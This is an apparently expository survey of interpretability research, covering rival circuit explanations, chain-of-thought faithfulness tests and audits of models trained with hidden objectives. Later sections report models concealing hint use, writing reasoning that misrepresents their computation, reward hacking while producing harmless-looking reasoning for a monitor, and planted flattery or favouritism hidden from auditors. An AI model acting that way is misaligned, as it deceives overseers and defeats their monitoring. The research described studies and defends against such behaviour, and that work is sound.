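One network that learned XOR has a circuit with two units in its first hidden layer. Both units have their highest activation when both inputs are 0, a lower one when the inputs differ, and their lowest when both inputs are 1. To interpret such a unit as a gate, an investigator has to pick a boundary and count activations above it as 1. For the first unit, a boundary of −0.003 gives NAND, and a boundary of 0.321 gives NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0.

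| A | B | Activation of either unit | Low boundary (NAND) | High boundary (NOR) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | highest | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | in between | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | in between | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | lowest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

XOR is 1 exactly when NAND is 1 and NOR is 0, so a circuit can compute XOR from one unit of each kind. But either unit can be the NAND, as long as the other is the NOR, and both versions passed.

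Méloux and colleagues list 24 valid interpretations of this circuit, 12 for each version. Some of these agree on the value of every unit for all four inputs. For example, in one interpretation, a unit in the second layer computes NAND OR NOR, and in another it just copies NAND. The two would differ only if NAND were 0 while NOR was 1, and no row of the table has that combination. If we treat interpretations that agree in this way as the same, the 24 shrink to six.

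The choice between NAND and NOR also arises partly because the method treats every unit as a gate with two values. "The activation falls as more inputs become 1" describes both units without requiring a boundary between those values. The explanations therefore probably conflict less than the raw counts suggest, though a count of six still means there is more than one explanation.

### How many explanations passed

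The same network had 59 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with 114,230 valid interpretations between them. Of the 56 XOR formulas that could fit into its layers, four passed the interchange test. A second network of the same design had 85 perfect circuits, averaging about 536 interpretations each. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the second network and found 159 mappings that passed, including some for each algorithm.

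The numbers grew quickly with the size of the network.

| Median number of explanations per network | Two units per hidden layer | Five units per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretations, starting from circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Mappings, starting from algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. The first row is an undercount, because there were too many large circuits to test. No network had exactly one interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one mapping. Networks trained on several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off at about four gates.

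Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They could not search the whole network, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that language models might be different, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### Rival circuits in language models

A researcher who has found one circuit in a language model can search for another, though nobody can list them all. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for a second circuit in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The task was to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. They penalised the second search for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each preferred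 the right name every time when all connections outside it were cut.

Cutting one of these circuits and keeping everything else reduced accuracy to about 46 per cent, no better than guessing, although nearly all of the other circuit was still there. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share matter a great deal, or a circuit that works alone may not work the same way while the rest of the network is running. In the second case, a circuit's success in isolation would be weak evidence of what the whole model normally does.

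Two circuits with different connections may carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a task where the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to predict D. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models in the Pythia family, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

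Repeating the search with equally common tokens also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks more or less arbitrarily from a set of interchangeable circuits. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The tests separated the two mechanisms.

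Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes that the circuits are interchangeable, at least for the name task in GPT-2. Mahale's concern is regulation, because the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how they work. Mahale ran a circuit search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software, and converted each usable circuit into a standard statement about the model. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the second most common placed it in the late layers.

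Much of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed on the layers 27 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for random sets of connections. The searches were therefore finding something, but not reliably enough for two auditors to produce the same statement. The circuits' behaviour also matched hardly better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with a single mechanism.

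The two results may not conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept one search method and varied the input, while Mahale varied the method, including how it disabled the rest of the network. Some of Mahale's circuits may therefore be poor explanations rather than good alternatives. The two studies also used different models and tasks, and Mahale used only one of each.

### Three accounts of group multiplication

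A permutation is a way of reordering a set of items. Five items have 120 permutations, and doing one after another always gives one of the 120. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and addition on a clock face, or modular addition, is another example. Several teams have trained networks with a single hidden layer to take any two of the 120 permutations and output the result of combining them. There are only 14,400 pairs, so researchers can test a network on all of them, as they can with modular addition.

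In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that these networks turn permutations into matrices, which are square tables of numbers. With two items, the swap is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying it by itself gives the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leaves both items in place, just as swapping twice does. On this account, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer.

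Later that year, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) gave a different account of the same kind of network. It reports that a unit's weights are nearly constant across certain sets of permutations called cosets. A typical coset contains the 24 permutations that send one particular item to one particular position. The two inputs to the unit cancel when the right answer is in this coset. Otherwise the unit is usually active and raises the logits of answers outside the coset. Each unit therefore gives partial information about the right answer, and many units together can single it out.

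Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) think, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, that both teams found real structure but missed how the units work together. In their account, the network stores a set of points that every permutation rearranges among themselves. For five items, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. The network has at least one unit for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, and together these units give the right answer the highest score.

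They proved that a single unit's weights fit this description if and only if they have both properties the earlier teams had noticed. Their account also explained why the networks in Chughtai's results learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The rarer kind needs at least 100 units instead of 25, because its smallest set has ten points instead of five.

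Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by trying to turn each one into a proof of the network's accuracy. Anyone can establish the accuracy by running all 14,400 pairs, but someone who understands the network should be able to take a shortcut. Their method had four steps:

1. Use the account to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Work out how far the right answer's logit leads the best wrong answer's in the idealised network.
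3. Work out the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the ideal ones and reduce that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than this difference.

If the lead is 5 and the difference can't exceed 3, for example, the real network must get that pair right. If the difference could be 6, the proof doesn't show whether the network gets that pair right. This method was tried on 100 trained networks.

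| Method | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from the coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Proof from the account by Wu and colleagues | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guaranteed accuracy averaged 50.4 per cent because the proof guaranteed nearly perfect accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that many of those networks did not have the structure they had described. Some, for example, lacked units for certain pairs of points. All 100 networks have the properties that the earlier teams noticed, so the new account is more detailed but applies to fewer networks.

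An accuracy guarantee of zero does not show that the coset account is false. Wu and colleagues had to choose how to turn an informal account into a proof, and they admit they may have been too pessimistic about the parts it leaves open. They were also testing a rival to their own account, so a proof by someone who favours cosets would be useful. The positive result is more convincing, because a valid proof of high accuracy holds no matter who wrote it.

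### Mappings that can fit almost any algorithm

Wu and colleagues could test the three accounts because each made specific claims about the weights. Matching an algorithm to a network is much easier when the investigator can choose any mapping between them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm for the task it performs.

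In the XOR networks, a mapping linked each step of the algorithm to particular units. In larger networks, a result may be spread across many units, so researchers first transform a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of these, and transform the result back. They usually allow only rotations and reflections. Sutter and colleagues considered allowing any reversible function.

The proof relies mainly on two assumptions. The first is that no two inputs give the same activations in a layer, so the input can always be recovered from the activations. The second is that for every possible answer, some set of activations in that layer will produce it. A sufficiently complicated transformation can then identify the input from the activations and look up the value the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, it can look up the algorithm's answer and choose activations that make the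 network produce it. The network's answers will always match the algorithm's, but only because the transformation contains the algorithm. The remaining assumptions are that the inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, that the network has enough suitably arranged units, and that it solves the task.

The proof does not show whether anyone could find such a mapping in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. They compared Pythia models of 31 million to 410 million weights with a simple algorithm for the name task. With a complicated enough transformation, the algorithm and the model agreed after essentially every swap, even in untrained models with random weights. In the largest model, they agreed at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

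This did not work for every algorithm they tried. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, they could not align an algorithm that begins by copying the first input. Agreement stayed near 50 per cent for every type of mapping, probably because their transformations were not powerful enough.

Restricting the mapping makes the test informative again. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations and reflections, agreement on the name task rose at about the same time in training as the model's own performance, and was nearly perfect only at the end. Testing the complicated mappings on new names also helped. They had worked on new sentences, but they failed when the names were not in the mappings' own training data. This suggests that they had memorised facts about particular names rather than captured how the model handles names in general.

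It is hard to justify restricting the mapping without knowing how networks store information. If a network stores something in a curved pattern, a rotation will miss it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that store sequences in such a pattern, but reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing an algorithm's variable this way. Rotations are therefore a sensible starting point for language models. Even they are not completely safe, since some matched the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task.

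### Features in untrained networks

Untrained networks with random weights are a useful control because they have learned nothing. If a method finds the same thing in them as in trained networks, its findings are not evidence of learning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations using only a few "features" at a time from a long list. Researchers hope these features will correspond to recognisable concepts.

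The lists are too long for people to examine, so researchers often have a language model examine them. They give the model passages on which a feature is active, and it writes a description of the feature. They then give it passages with certain words marked, and it uses the description to judge whether the marks are in the right places. A high score on this test means the description fits the feature well.

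Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. The scores for the trained and random models were often similar, especially for the larger models. When they replaced each token's embedding in trained models with fresh noise every time the token appeared, the scores were close to chance, so the scores were not meaningless. Features in the random models followed patterns in the text, but those patterns could have come from the text alone, since even random weights preserve much of the structure of their input.

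Finding a pattern is not enough to show what caused it, as with the polygons on Cambrian moulds. But Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained models from the random ones by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In the random models, most features responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues argue that a good average score is not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has succeeded, but they do not conclude that sparse autoencoders fail on trained models.

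### Whether an explanation has to be unique

It may not matter that many explanations pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts a network's behavior and lets people change that behavior. An engineer who wants to stop a model from giving a certain answer may not care whether another set of units would have worked as well.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three small language models on questions that take two steps, such as naming the villain in the film whose hero is Simba. Yavuz chose 12 units for each question and copied in their activations from a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, Simba, to the correct one, Scar. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units, and in 17 of the 28 cases found two subsets with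 no units in common that were each enough to change the answer. In those 17 cases, neither subset can be called the only place where the model stores the answer.

A successful intervention can also be misleading. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 units to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. However, replacing the 12 units' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on the units being on, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular country. Similarly, Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions used to support the coset account on a network that they knew could not work that way, and the results still favoured the account.

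These cases are a reason to require several kinds of evidence. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with five dimensions for evaluating such claims. More criteria would remove some bad explanations, but need not leave only one. A mapping that looks up every answer, for instance, would probably fail the proof test, since checking it would take about as long as running every input. Chen and colleagues still found many circuits when they required each one to be accurate and small, and the rest of the network to be unable to do the task without it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help much, because one extra unit is a poor reason to reject a completely different account.

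Several explanations may also be correct at once. Physicists can describe a planet's motion in terms of forces or energy and get the same orbit. Chen and colleagues similarly regard each circuit as a valid way of performing the task rather than *the* mechanism. This view works well when the descriptions are compatible, as the two early accounts of group multiplication partly turned out to be. It works less well for Mahale's statements, because a model cannot depend mainly on both its early and its late layers for the same task. At least one of those statements must be wrong, unless the behaviour has no definite location in that model.

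## A model's stated reasoning as evidence of how it computed

Anyone can ask a language model how it reached an answer, and the reply is usually clear and confident. The reply could help researchers choose between rival explanations of the network only if it depends on the computation it describes. In a few cases, researchers have traced the computation and compared it with the model's account. More often, they have changed the question and checked whether the account mentions the change.

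### An addition and two accounts of it

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths. One estimates the sum at about 92. Another handles only the last digits. When one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, a feature on this path becomes active and favours answers ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so together the paths give the right answer.

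They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied with the method that children learn at school.

| Part of the sum | Traced inside the model | Model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5 | 6 + 9 = 15 |
| Tens | The sum is near 92 | Carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |

The reply is partly right, since the network does combine the 6 and the 9, but nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, a separate process from the one by which it learned to do them.

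The tracing method comes from a companion paper, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It has four steps:

1. Train a large set of features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, to reproduce the output of the model's ordinary units. Haiku's set had 30 million, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.
2. For one prompt, add error terms to make up for whatever the features get wrong, and copy the original model's attention patterns. The combined system then gives exactly the original output.
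3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. With attention held fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum of these contributions.
4. Discard the weak contributions, and group and label the remaining features by hand.

The features might reach the same output by a different route from the original units, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the result on the original model by reversing the activations of one group of features at a time. The results are good evidence for separate paths. Reversing the features for the last digit of either number disrupted the last-digit path but left the rough sum mostly intact, and reversing those for the rough size of either number had the opposite effect.

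The changes in the final answer are weaker evidence. With the final 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the last column. But the schoolbook method also gives 98 for 39 + 59, so this answer fits both accounts. With the final 9 suppressed, the model answered 91, though adding 6 to itself in the last column would give 92.

No single figure measures how much of the computation is left unexplained. The features' average reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7 per cent. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the features without error terms produced the same next token as the original model on only half of a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. In one representative example from that model, the features accounted for 61 per cent of the influence on the output by a strict measure. The method also doesn't explain why attention moves information from one place to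 another. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

The trace is therefore also an interpretation, and there is already another one. Ameisen and colleagues discuss work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who describe addition in language models as a clock algorithm that uses several moduli at once. The two descriptions seem broadly compatible, and both differ from the method in the model's reply.

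### Planting a hint in the question

Researchers have traced few answers this way because it takes so much effort. Most tests use only a model's text. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then add a hint that points to a particular answer and ask again. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, so a full account of the reasoning should mention it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. The example questions in the prompts always had the right answer in the same position, and the models often chose that position for a new question even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. In their chain of thought, the reasoning they wrote out step by step, the models defended the wrong answers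 in detail and never mentioned the pattern.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are models trained to write long chains of thought before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 reasoning models with published weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint.

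| What the hint claimed | Answers that switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

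The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, but individual models ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size was a poor predictor of the rate, as two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. Models mentioned hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but under 2 per cent of helpful ones.

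These percentages depend heavily on the details of the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent here, nearly twice its earlier rate, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge may have been more lenient, and the model itself may have changed. Scores for the same text can also vary widely with the scoring method. For the professor hint, a second procedure that began with a keyword search gave a rate of 97.3 per cent instead of 53.9. Many chains of thought evidently mentioned the professor in ways that the judge did not count as relying on the professor's opinion.

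The test may also count some honest omissions as failures. The sixth hint reordered the options, and only 186 answers switched, some perhaps by accident. If accidental switches were equally common with the earlier-conversation hint, they could make up over a quarter of its 650 cases, and in those cases there would have been no influence to report. Accidental switches would not explain the lowest scores, though, and even the best model left out roughly one hint in ten.

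A planted hint is also an artificial cause. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations by experiment without planting one. It cites work by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions instead, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?" At least one of the two arguments must be wrong, whatever the model did internally. The 2026 paper adds examples of chains of thought that omit important parts of a decision, but it leaves a systematic study for later, so it doesn't show how common such omissions are in ordinary use.

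### What a missing hint shows

The main objection to hint tests is that an account can be accurate but incomplete. A network does many things in parallel, and a paragraph of text can describe only some of them. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse incomplete accounts with unfaithful ones, meaning accounts that misrepresent the computation.

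They looked at chains of thought that never mention the hint and asked whether these still carry its effect. Let *x* be the original question and *c* the reasoning that the model writes for it. Adding a hint gives a new question *x*ₕ and new reasoning *c*ₕ. The researchers can combine any question with any reasoning and measure *p*, the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

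indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10 per cent with the original question and reasoning. Adding the hint to the question while keeping the reasoning the same raises this to 30 per cent, and changing only the reasoning raises it from 10 to 50 per cent. The direct effect is then 20 percentage points and the indirect effect 40. If the reasoning had no influence on the answer, the indirect effect would be zero.

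Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had an indirect effect, through the stated reasoning, in all three small models they tested and on all three sets of questions. Most of the effect was direct when tags in the question gave the answer outright, but more of it passed through the reasoning when black squares marked the suggested option.

A model's stated reasoning can help cause its answer without mentioning what shaped that reasoning. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests how this could happen. A model makes many small choices as it writes, such as which consideration to raise next, and a hint can bias each of them without making any single step illogical. A reader would see real reasons for the answer but could not tell why opposing reasons were missing.

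Zaman and Srivastava's other main argument is less convincing. They sampled many responses to each hinted question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, this chance reached about 0.9 with 16 responses to the professor hint. They take the rise as a sign that a single response often lacks room for everything. But the chance of at least one mention can only go up as *k* increases. If each response had an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the figure for 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89, yet someone who read one response would still see no mention of the hint 87 per cent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava reply that the figure hardly rose for the other two kinds of hint in the small models, so the type of hint must matter. It does, but different chances of a mention per response would explain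 those results equally well.

Their automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions, with 36 per cent precision and 31 per cent recall. They repeated two of their other tests using only reasoning that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions held.

### Reasoning that a model needs

Haiku gave its account of 36 + 59 after it had answered, so the account cannot have helped to produce the 95. A chain of thought written before the answer can help, because each token becomes part of the input for later ones. The model can store an intermediate result in the text and use it later. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad rather than a narrative. METR's experiments suggest that the scratchpad may contain enough information for developers to monitor a model,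 even if it is incomplete.

If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, the necessary steps should appear in the text. In 2025 Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this by making hints harder to use. Chen, Crosier Samuel and Weninger later repeated the experiment with science questions. Simple wrong hints changed answers much more often than the model mentioned them, but the gap was not as large for hints that took several steps to work out. This supports the idea that models cannot easily hide reasoning they need to write down. But models may also ignore hints that are hard to use, which would leave them nothing to disclose.

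Some evidence comes from more realistic tasks. In their paper on chain of thought, Barez and colleagues describe work by Bowen Baker and colleagues in which the reasoning of AI agents revealed that the agents were exploiting flaws in how their work was scored. Barez and colleagues accept that reasoning may be more informative on hard tasks, but want researchers to check this for each task.

Researchers can test whether a model relied on its stated reasoning by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, reworded them and inserted mistakes, and found that the effect varied a great deal between tasks. Barez and colleagues give an example in which someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still gives 12 as the square root of 144, so it evidently did not need that step. Zaman and Srivastava replaced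 whole chains of thought with three dots, and the answer changed in over a fifth of cases in many of their settings.

Neither outcome is easy to interpret. The answer can stay the same because the model has a second way to reach it, even if it normally uses the one in the text. The answer can also change because the damaged text is unlike anything the model would write, which might disrupt the computation whether or not the missing step mattered.

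Lindsey and colleagues could avoid some of these problems by looking inside Haiku as it wrote. They compared three pieces of reasoning:

- **A real calculation.** The model needed the square root of 0.64, and the trace shows it working out the square root of 64. Suggesting a different final answer did not change this step.
- **A guess.** The model needed the cosine of 23,423 and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The trace contains no sign of a calculation, though it could have missed one.
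- **Working backwards.** The model needed the same cosine, but the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, the cosine changed to match.

All three were written before the final answer and read as ordinary working. In the third case the 0.8 did contribute to the answer of 4, so a test that deleted or changed it might have seemed to show honest reasoning, even though the text misrepresents where the number came from. The sample is small, and the researchers who chose it had a good idea of what they would find, but it shows that reasoning isn't trustworthy just because it was written before the answer.

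A model can also depend on its chain of thought for reasons unrelated to what the words appear to mean. Jacob Pfau and colleagues found that, with suitable training, models could solve some problems only when they were given meaningless filler tokens before answering. Other researchers found that models trained on corrupted reasoning performed comparably to models trained on correct reasoning. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt showed that a model can encode information in text that looks ordinary to a human reader.

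### How training can change what the text reveals

A muscle scar is a physical by-product of attachment and isn't shaped by how it looks to palaeontologists. A language model, however, learns to write explanations from human examples, and developers may then reward explanations that read well. A network that carried the 1 and one that did not could therefore both learn to describe carrying. If both describe it equally often, the description doesn't change the odds between them, just as the two pairs of scars didn't change the odds between anatomies A and B in the invented mollusc.

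Rewarding a model for how its stated reasoning looks can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence. Baker and colleagues found that when they rewarded a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor, it learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. The monitor had worked earlier because training hadn't pushed the model to satisfy it. Fossil muscle scars don't have this problem, because studying them doesn't change how they formed.

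Rewarding only the final answer does not put the same pressure on the text, but it doesn't guarantee accurate reasoning either. According to Young, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that this kind of training at first made models acknowledge hints somewhat more often, but the improvement then levelled off. They also found that in settings where training taught models to exploit a hint for reward, under 2 per cent of their reasoning mentioned the hint.

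A preference for short responses could also affect whether a model mentions a cue. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans compared responses that mentioned a cue with responses from the same model that did not. The response without the mention was shorter in 69 to 82 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. Yanda Chen and colleagues found the opposite: reasoning was longer when it left out the hint. The effect of rewarding brevity therefore probably differs between models.

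Training can also strengthen the link between a model's stated reasoning and its computation. Chua and Evans found that when a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which is from the same developer but lacks the special training in reasoning. Sree Harsha Tanneru and colleagues penalised inconsistent explanations during training, but had only partial success on complex problems. Turpin and colleagues later trained models to admit when they exploited their rewards. Zaman and Srivastava point out that the test cases in that study closely resembled the training cases, so the models may have learned to mention particular tricks rather than whatever caused their answers.

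The final answer a user sees may be less informative than the model's written reasoning. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because there is little reason to discuss sources in a short answer to a multiple-choice question. Either way, a customer who receives only the answer misses any mention of the hint that appears only in the reasoning.

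Many researchers still rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning from 2024 and 2025, and found that 217 treated the stated reasoning as an account of the model's computation. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did.

### What models can report about their own states

A model that explains its arithmetic poorly may still have some access to its own states. Some self-reports are easier to check than an account of a method. For example, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that language models can often predict whether they will answer a question correctly. But a model could do this by recognising which questions are usually hard, without any information about its own state. Barez and colleagues' survey of mechanistic interpretability lists models that interpret themselves as one of six research orientations, and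 treats validating such self-reports as a problem in its own right.

Lindsey and colleagues found part of the mechanism behind Haiku's reports of whether it can answer a question. Features for being unable to answer are active by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for knowing the answer, which suppress the default ones. By changing these features, the researchers could make the model respond as if it knew something it did not, or as if it did not know something it did. These reports therefore depend on an internal state, which no one has shown for the model's account of adding by carrying.

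That state differs slightly from the one the report describes. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for a paper by a particular researcher, the name was familiar enough to suppress the default, and the model named a paper by other people. The mechanism responded to the model's recognition of the name, which is only a rough guide to whether the model could name one of the researcher's papers.

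## Auditing a model for a hidden objective from outside and from inside

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task well, and to conceal that objective. Four teams tried to identify the objective, and three succeeded, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues in *AuditBench* (2026).

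Researchers call this an auditing game. The planted objective provides ground truth for checking the auditors' answers. Researchers can plant objectives in as many models as they can train, whereas palaeontologists can check an ostracod's classification only when a specimen's limbs happen to be preserved.

Results from one model and four teams are weak evidence about which methods work in general, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer. To make the game repeatable, Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same model to AI agents instead of people. Sheshadri and colleagues adopted this approach and made many more models to audit.

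### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictitious AI called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, but others appear only in particular circumstances. For example, some models slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

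Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. At first the models often confessed when asked. The researchers collected these confessions, rewrote them to remove the admission, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half of the models, the training also penalised the original confessions. With two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of concealing it, they produced four models for each behaviour.

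The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses makes success easier, so the differences between tools matter more than the success rates themselves.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Runs that found the behaviour |
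|---|---|---|
| None | Outside | 35.5% |
| Target continues many pieces of raw text | Outside | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages | Outside | 53.2% |
| Target continues replies that begin with chosen words | Outside | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, an automatic tester | Outside | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to encourage honesty | Inside | 22.3% |

The three best tools used a second model, which wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results at once. When the agent had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded no more often than with chat alone. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion, the agent never used it.

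The five inside tools did better than chat alone in only one of the four training conditions.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Confessions penalised | Average effect of inside tools | Raw text completion, with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | No | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% success |
| Documents | Yes | Down 3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Demonstrations | No | Little change | Modest gain |
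| Demonstrations | Yes | Down 3.8 points | Gain of at most 2.1 points |

Extra access should not make an auditor do worse, since the agent could have ignored the inside tools and only chatted with the model. The drops in performance therefore reflect how the agent used its time, and a more capable auditor might avoid them. The bottom row is more worrying because neither outside nor inside methods helped much against models that had learned from demonstrations and then gone through the stricter concealment training.

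### What behaviour, training data and internal features revealed

Some of the planted behaviours were easy to find by talking to the model. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. With Petri's reports, it did so in only 37, because it relied on the reports and explored less on its own. But the reports helped it identify deference to users who are wrong, raising its successes from 17 runs to 41. Deference often takes several turns to appear, and Petri holds long conversations.

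Other successes came from getting a model to reproduce its training data. One model that had learned to praise Anthropic researchers showed little sign of this when it responded as an assistant, but when it wrote the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. None of the inside tools helped with this behaviour.

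This is outside access, but it provides information about training that an outsider would not normally have. It also partly explains the 86.6 per cent success rate, because the researchers had planted the behaviour by training those models on documents, and the tool made them write documents. The method may not work as well on a tendency that arose in another way.

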